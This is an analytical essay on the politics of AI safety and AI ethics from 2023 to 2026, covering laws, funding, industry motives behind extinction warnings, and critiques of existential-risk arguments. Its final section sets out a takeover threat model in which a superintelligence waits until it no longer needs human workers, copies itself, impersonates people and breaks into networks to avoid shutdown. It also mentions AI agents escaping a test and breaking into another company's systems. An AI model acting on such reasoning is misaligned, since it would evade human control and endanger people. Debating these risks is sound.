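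President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to the summit. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that within days many of them faced dismissal in a wider purge of recently hired federal workers.

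The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also ran the institute's consortium of outside partners. In March 2025 NIST sent those partners a revised agreement, which instructed scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. If existential risk had displaced fairness in Washington's policy, NIST would be unlikely to have removed "safety" in the same document. By June the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as NBC News reported in *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

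Some of AI safety's concerns nevertheless survived because officials could describe them as matters of national security. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the renamed centre's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Two months later, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name too and refocused it on innovation and adoption. It also restarted a task group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups still has "bias effects" in its title, but NIST describes its work as addressing misinformation, data leaks and faulty reasoning, not the disparities by gender and skin type reported in "Gender Shades". The group works with an intelligence research agency so that analysts can use language models with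 confidence.

### What the new laws cover

In the United States, the laws closest to AI safety's concerns have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, a requirement that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state.

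None of this legislation is strictly about extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The concern about loss of control comes directly from AI safety. But the law's threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, and many people who think superintelligence is a fantasy could support it.

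The law leaves out most of what AI ethics studies. An algorithm like the one Obermeyer's team examined could leave far more than 50 patients sicker, but the law would not cover it, because the harm would come from many thousands of separate decisions and the algorithm would not be a frontier model. Whether that omission amounts to displacement depends on how other laws treat such harms.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, schools and policing. Companies must manage risks, examine training data for bias and ensure human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July has delayed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, including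 extra duties to assess "systemic risks" from the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. The part of the Act closest to AI safety has therefore taken effect before the part closest to AI ethics.

The same amendment, however, banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The Act's earlier bans, including those on social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition at work, had applied since February 2025. European legislators still act against present harms, but they have been quicker to ban a few flagrant abuses than to impose routine checks on the employers and banks whose software may discriminate unnoticed.

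American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 AI measures adopted in 38 states during 2025, and very few of them concerned catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the main one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which does address catastrophic risk. Illinois, which passed the toughest audit rule for frontier developers, also has a law against discriminatory AI in employment, in force since January 2026. Congress's one notable AI statute of this period, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The main federal bills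 on frontier AI were still proposals in December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The number of laws passed can overstate what a government has done about present harms. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found 18 audits on the websites of 391 employers. Colorado passed a much broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Technology companies and the governor wanted changes, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its requirements from February 2026 to the end of June. In December 2025, Trump singled out the law in an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that banning unequal outcomes might force models to give false answers.

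### What makes a developer hold back a model

SB 53 and similar laws partly write into law something AI companies had already invented, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy naming the dangerous capabilities that would trigger safeguards. For example, the company tests whether a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a set threshold, the company has to add protections before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further.

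Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, finds that the frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Most of the frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, so a model could work worse for Black users, spread stereotypes at scale, or disadvantage Black applicants for housing or jobs without obliging the company to act. Silva notes two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

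Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears when a model becomes good enough at something, but discrimination often comes from a crude system, and it depends on what a landlord or hospital does with the output. Developers also commonly forbid discriminatory uses in other policies, and they often publish the results of bias tests alongside a new model.

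But as Silva points out, a poor result on those tests normally creates no duty to hold the model back. The two exceptions show that a company can write such a duty if it wants to. The list of dangers also depends on companies' choices, not only on the technology. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, and a few months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

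Silva also argues that the frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, and more so now that three states require the frameworks. Such displacement would be slow, and comparing budgets within a single year could not detect it.

### Money and staff

Grunewald's 2023 analysis, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, was the first serious attempt to test the distraction argument against data. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the safety camp. In a statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. For most other topics, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the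 effect from zero. Grunewald calls the evidence weak, and the model's assumption that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of search is surely false. Several prominent critics, including Bender and Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news.

The grants are more persuasive evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's research institute got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two in 2023. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on grants, so they may have chosen some of these before the alarm over extinction, and the totals might have been higher without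 it. But the critics' worst fear, that the money would disappear, had not come true.

Grunewald also cited Biden's executive order. It was sound evidence about policy in 2023, but not about policy in the long term, because Trump revoked it within 15 months.

Funding for work on AI's social effects has since grown, and American philanthropy has not abandoned present harms to focus on extinction risk. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering democracy, education, labour, culture and security. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts spending on AI safety by Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, at about $46 million in 2023. The figures come from different years, and much of Humanity AI's money will go to work that researchers at FAccT would not call AI ethics. They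 also exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which gives the safety side its real financial advantage.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for putting present harms first partly because researchers have less to spend. The two fields can grow together while money is plentiful, but cuts to government research funding make the trade-off that Swoboda and colleagues concede in principle a practical one.

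The most specific allegations of influence concern who works in government offices and who helps draft policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards speculative risks. Horizon denied pushing any particular policy. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order.

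AI safety's funders did gain unusual access, and critics are right to want it disclosed. But the results don't fit the charge of displacement very well. The best evidence of the funders' influence concerns an order that also did a great deal about discrimination. Politico also found that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were backing a separate fellowship that placed AI advisers in the Senate, so AI safety's funders were not the only ones paying for staff.

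### Who weakened the protections?

If existential-risk advocates did not undo the protections against present harms, the obvious alternative explanation is opposition from companies that dislike regulation. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* argues that while "doomers and ethicists" fight each other, large technology companies and investors are preparing to oppose practical controls on AI, whatever their motive. One executive wanted no regulation until there was "some meaningful harm that is actually happening", which dismisses the concerns of both camps. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility among its enemies. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million, and its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act.

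The European delay fits this explanation well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. Only the high-risk rules were delayed. The European Commission also had a technical reason for the delay, since the standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Nothing in this account involves an existential-risk lobby working against the high-risk rules.

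Industry lobbying is a weaker explanation for what happened to the American institute, because AI companies didn't ask the government to gut it. Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. The companies were also serving their own interests. The institute tested models by agreement and could not fine anyone, and they may well prefer that to a regulator.

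The administration had its own motives, which were partly ideological. Its 2025 AI plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Ideology is enough to explain why fairness research suffered under that policy, without any theory about superintelligence. It also helps explain why work on biological weapons survived. Lawfare observes that the harms AI ethics emphasises sound left-wing in American politics, while many people worried about catastrophe get on better with Washington's national security hawks.

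Britain is the harder case, because there the government cut bias from the institute's remit and kept loss of control. But in the speech announcing the institute's new name, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" and talked mostly about growth (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The timing suggests American influence. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came days after Vance's speech in Paris, where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on responsible AI.

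AI safety's advocates still bear some responsibility for this. In 2023 they persuaded the British government that the most powerful models needed a dedicated institution, and the government built one on the understanding that others would deal with discrimination. By the time a minister with different priorities arrived, officials had already described bias, though part of the institution's remit, as a job for others.

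## Do warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them?

Companies rarely tell the public that their product might kill everyone, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement to roughly that effect in 2023 and kept building. In September 2026 most of the same people asked for a slowdown. Many critics conclude that the warnings must be good for business, but they disagree about how. Some think customers will want a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Others expect frightened governments to write rules that suit the largest companies. Still others think people who fear a rogue machine will forget to blame the company that made it. Columnists often combine these three charges, though evidence for one may not support the others.

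### The critics' case, from 2023 to 2026

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 contains an early version of the argument. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The race also makes war more dangerous by speeding up work on AI weapons. The editorial also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion of AI's risks, at the expense of others with something to contribute.

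The claim about a race has held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) still gives fear of leaving AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers" as a reason to build it. The claim about regulation has held up less well, since legislators in California and New York passed their laws on the most powerful models largely because they were worried about catastrophe.

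Critics in autumn 2026 were more suspicious of the executives who issued the warnings. Lennard found the timing suspect, because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She also pointed out that the people who profit from AI will probably profit from investment in AI safety. She thinks it is a waste of time to speculate about whether the executives believe their warnings, because the warnings are convenient for them either way.

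In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball questions the authority of the people issuing the warnings. He notes that a 27-year-old junior researcher set off the panic by repeating claims that Bostrom and others had made for years. He complains that journalists hardly asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. In his view, the industry has long cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seems to believe it. Anyone who argues over whether the probability is 10 percent or 1 percent has already accepted the industry's framing.

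In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, calls it bizarre that an industry describes AI as essential and inevitable while giving it a significant chance of exterminating everyone within a few years. He looks for the explanation in the industry's social world. Longtermists, effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) and "rationalists" (an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays) are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people sounding the alarm. Neither Ball nor Marshall describes the warnings as simple fraud.

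### Does fear sell AI?

A writer in Undark argued that "doomsaying is great marketing". On this account, a distant fear of extinction creates a nearer fear of being left behind among businesses and schools that haven't adopted AI. In *The psychology of AI doom*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot to investors.

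For this charge to be true, the warnings must bring in customers or investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry, which is surely the simpler explanation. In September 2026, as Lennard acknowledges, AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. That isn't decisive either. Anthropic's own shares weren't trading yet, and investors who were impressed by the technology may still have sold because they expected a slowdown.

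Whether a warning helps a company also depends on the kind of danger it describes. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, saying that people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The model became famous, though it looks weak by current standards. That warning was good publicity because it implied that the model worked too well. A warning that developers can't control their models is a much worse advertisement, because a customer such as a bank wants software that follows instructions as well as being capable. The July breach at Hugging Face gave such customers a reason to wait.

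Companies' statements to investors are better evidence. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The political scientist Dave Karpf adds that Anthropic approached its stock-market flotation boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf, 2026). Even if the Center is right, this shows only that capability attracts investors. To find out whether the warning adds to the attraction, somebody would have to show investors the same pitch with and without it.

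### Who gains from the rules?

The charge of regulatory capture depends on a longer chain of events. The companies have to want certain rules, those rules have to either hurt rivals more than the companies themselves or replace tougher ones, and fear of extinction has to help get the rules passed. Lobbying records and the text of the laws can show most of this.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco companies responded to scientific evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies discovered that they could point to future harm instead. None of the executives who signed the pause letter in March 2023 stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating an AI Act about documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen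 repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

The sequence is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. Few of the European companies that asked for the later delay to the Act's high-risk rules were known for warning about extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they plotted it.

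The companies' lobbying has been inconsistent and doesn't fit either side's account well. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, and licensing is a well-known way to keep out competitors. Yet OpenAI was also lobbying in Brussels to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category, and in 2024 it opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for that bill to be softened, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and a year later endorsed SB 53. Money from the two companies has also gone to opposite sides in national politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for the political fund that targeted Alex Bores, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

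SB 53 and the RAISE Act are poorly suited to protecting large AI companies from start-ups, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as Anthropic. A subtler kind of regulatory capture fits the evidence better. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has mostly advocated transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs, and concedes that these are not enough. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one, and it may gain a good deal if legislators who have passed a light law then see no need for a stricter one. Supporters of such laws reply that nothing stronger could have passed. The lobbying would look the same under either explanation, so the records alone can't settle which is right.

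Consolidation could also happen without anybody planning it. Matthew Petti argues in Reason (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated. For example, a ban on publishing the most powerful models would protect the companies that keep theirs secret, even if legislators passed it only to prevent bioweapons.

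### Blaming the machine

A newspaper can describe the July breach as OpenAI's models escaping from a test, or as OpenAI running a test that broke into another company's systems. Only the second description makes a company responsible. Gebru and colleagues were worried about wording that hides this responsibility when they objected to the pause letter's talk of "digital minds" in 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad has made a related complaint that companies use existential risk to present themselves as the careful ones, which reduces the pressure to fix harms they are causing now.

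Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, calls one version of the mistake the Skynet fallacy, after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of containment. But he thinks failed alignment is a much more likely cause of catastrophe than malicious machines, and that science-fiction scenarios frighten people without pointing them towards any realistic policy.

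Some experimental evidence supports the idea that language shifts blame. For "Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?" (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the same kind of AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like people thought the system was, and with it how they divided responsibility among the humans involved. That study was about paintings and included no warnings of extinction. A direct test would give people warnings like those Hoes and Gilardi used, then ask who should pay when a hiring program discriminates.

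Courts seem less willing than readers to blame software instead of the company that uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a man who got wrong information about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay him. So at least one company has tried to blame its software, though its argument did not involve superintelligence.

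Many of the people who warn of extinction also blame the developers directly. Coxon accuses two companies, not their chatbots, of "gambling with our lives", and the pause letter called for liability for harm caused by AI. The charge is more plausible against executives who warn about AI in general terms, but it still has the least evidence of the three.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is one of the most widely read among rationalists, thinks all the cynical explanations are "clearly false". He gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

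Alexander first points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly permanent at 10 percent or more. He also cites Bengio and Hinton, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

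Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public. Coxon probably gave up millions. People who risk or give up that much money and call their former employer reckless are probably not trying to promote it. Swoboda and colleagues mention a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the US financial regulator, which alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. If OpenAI profited from alarm, it would have had little reason to discourage staff from raising concerns.

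This refutes the idea that companies invented the worry, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they use it. Alexander also separates insiders from outsiders too neatly. He says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for a decade when he resigned. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. These ties don't make anyone insincere, and the typical academic in the survey has none, but an expert can be outside the companies and still be close to people with a stake in them.

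Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. He links to a 62-page record of a debate about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avert an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

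The 2013 debate is excellent evidence that Amodei did not make up the danger to sell Claude, but it can't show that the warning has no commercial use now. A doctor who has always believed in exercise may open a chain of gyms, and her advice to exercise will then be both sincere and profitable. Karpf (2026), a harsh critic of the industry, says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings aren't just marketing hype and that the people giving them believe what they say, but that this is no reason for the rest of us to believe them. A week later, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay the IPO.

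Sincere fear can even be a reason to go faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises Alexander for wanting to keep open a plan in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI well ahead of everyone else, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin regards Alexander as a hero but thinks this plan is functionally the same as that of technologists who openly want to dominate the world, since both require the good guys to accelerate. Customers and shareholders might be unable to tell a company that followed Alexander's plan out of dread from one that wanted to win.

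Finally, Alexander says that if the corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". There are good reasons to agree. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products, and that frightening the public is a dangerous way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril finds that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, which he takes as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a sign that the strategy is bad. The September warnings led to a lawsuit against the companies and a rebuke from President Trump, who asked why they would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

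But market leaders do sometimes profit from regulation of a dangerous product. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and smaller rivals called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising help the company that already leads the market. Companies also try plans that fail. Alexander's argument works well against a conspiracy theory in which executives privately think AI is harmless, but much less well against Lennard or Karpf, whose arguments require only that people tend to find a way of doing good that doesn't hurt their business.

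### A lawsuit and an unlikely coalition

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

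If the plaintiffs are right, the warnings have a commercial use apart from advertising. They help rivals justify an agreement to stop racing, which could save all of them money. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could discuss safety without breaking competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

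The evidence of a secret agreement is thin so far. American law requires the plaintiffs to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public isn't one. Altman also weakened the claim that they shared a goal by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, believes the danger is real, and says AI "could kill us all" if private companies settle its safety among themselves. His clients argue that the risk makes a private arrangement between the companies worse.

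Two months later Anthropic faced nearly the opposite accusation. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, of weakening its pledges and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Constantin reports two of the Center for AI Safety's complaints: that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

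These are the critics' charges of marketing and regulatory capture, nearly word for word, but the Center organised the statement, and it had also organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who both fear extinction, signed the new statement, as did the TESCREAL critic Émile Torres and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on algorithmic bias. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed it too. They can't all agree about the risk, but they agree that a company shouldn't be able to justify whatever it does by its good intentions.

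The coalition makes it hard to treat existential-risk advocates and AI companies as a single interest group. It doesn't prove the accusations, and some of the signatories have their own interests, including the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, which compete with Anthropic for attention and sometimes for customers. Before the statement appeared, Amodei answered this kind of criticism by arguing that careful companies have to succeed commercially to make others compete on safety. He says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Investors and regulators will be able to judge that claim better by what the company does when prudence and profit conflict.

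### Motive and truth

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and then hears a warning from Amodei. If he would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. If he was twice as likely to give it if the danger was real, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't normally make the warning evidence of safety. For the estimate to fall, companies would have to be more likely to warn when there was no danger, perhaps because they hide real hazards and advertise imaginary ones.

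The same discount applies to people who play down the risk. LeCun has a company to run, and so do the investors who fund campaigns against regulation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that safety warnings are a corporate "psyop" because they want AI to stay unregulated. Johnston isn't neutral either, since he signed the statement against Anthropic and runs a group that campaigns against the big AI companies, but ignoring everyone with an interest in the answer would leave hardly anyone to listen to.

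Marshall ran into this problem two days after his first article. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he agrees with a friend that the risks of AI may be real even if the people warning about them are strange. The friend had sent him a RAND report, whose proposals he found sensible, especially the demand that public institutions take part in decisions about AI. But its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Ord and their circle. He doesn't trust these people and doesn't know who the reliable narrators are.

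Part of his difficulty goes away if one asks what each source is cited to support. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, and a reader who dislikes Bostrom can still look for the mistake in that argument. Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing drastically fast since the summer of 2026 is partly a report of what he has seen inside Anthropic. Outsiders can test the models a company sells, but they have to take its word about the ones it keeps to itself, so the company's motives matter a great deal there.

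The philosopher Huw Price, another signatory of the statement against Anthropic, objects to dismissing the warnings for a different reason. In *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, he and Matthew Connolly argue that influential people should consider what happens if they are wrong, and that the journal had failed to. Ignoring a warning because its source is self-interested saves some trouble if the warning is false, but risks catastrophe if it is true. The editorial's supporters can answer that false warnings also do harm, particularly if this one feeds an arms race. How much weight either harm deserves depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which nobody can work out from the flotation documents.

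## Is the case for existential risk strong enough to be assumed?

Someone who ignores every executive's warning still has to decide whether the danger is real. The argument for it is that an AI given badly specified goals could become a machine that people can't switch off. Critics repeatedly raise four doubts about this argument. They say nobody has shown that extinction is likely enough to build a research field or a body of law around, though few say it is impossible.

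### The standards of safety engineering

In November 2026 WIRED asked ten experts what the real nightmares about AI are. One of them was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, she separated real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed out that risk assessment is already a field with rigorous standards and methods.

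Those methods come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers first describe a system and how and where people will use it. They list what could go wrong, trace each failure to its causes, and show that the worst failures are rare enough to tolerate. For an airliner, regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from parts they can test. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

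Estimates of extinction risk have no comparable support. Carlsmith's, one of the most careful, multiplies six judgments (65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent) to get a risk of about 5 percent by 2070, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Lowering each judgment by ten points would cut the result to below 2 percent, and raising each by ten (stopping at 100) would bring it to about 13 percent. Few people would claim that their guesses about future technology are accurate to within ten points. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) adds that the uncertainties may be linked, in which case multiplying the guesses can mislead.

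However, safety engineers don't assume a hazard is harmless just because they can't quantify it. Nobody has a good way to calculate the probability that flight software contains a fatal error, so aviation standards instead require stricter design, review and testing the worse the consequences of an error would be. Manufacturers also have to show that their aircraft are safe, so a new aircraft that sometimes left the runway for reasons its manufacturer didn't understand would not be certified merely because nobody had proved it would crash.

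The extinction estimates fail that standard, but so does the release of almost any frontier model, because developers can't reliably predict how their models will behave outside test conditions. Khlaaf might well accept this. In the AI Now Institute's *what really happened when openai bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. Her criticism is a strong reason not to assume any particular probability of extinction, but it gives little reason to be less concerned.

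### Could people just stop it?

The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the threat of a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer by advising people not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues call this reasoning the checkpoints argument, which holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could have stopped it.

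The fullest version is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They argue from biology that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment, and that intelligence isn't the deciding factor. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

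AI does none of these things at present. It depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so it doesn't compete with them for resources. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to keep humanity alive. To manage without people, it would need automated mines, ports, power stations and chip factories, and robotics advances far more slowly than software. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider. They would have another chance with weapons, since a government would have to decide to put an autonomous system in charge of them.

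But an AI's dependence on people may only delay a takeover. A system that understood it needed power-station workers could also understand that it should wait until it no longer did, and companies are already trying to automate as much of the economy as they can. The comparison with plants isn't very reassuring either. People depend on plants and have still cut down a great deal of forest, and the crops that farmers keep alive have no control over what happens to them. An AI that preserved humanity as a workforce could leave nearly everyone alive and still cause what Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

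Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to intervene once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and break into military networks without anyone granting it access. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. Part of this is true by definition, because a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field, including persuasion and hacking, would outdo them at these tasks. But the definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a system, or how far brilliant planning could make up for having no direct way to act in the physical world.

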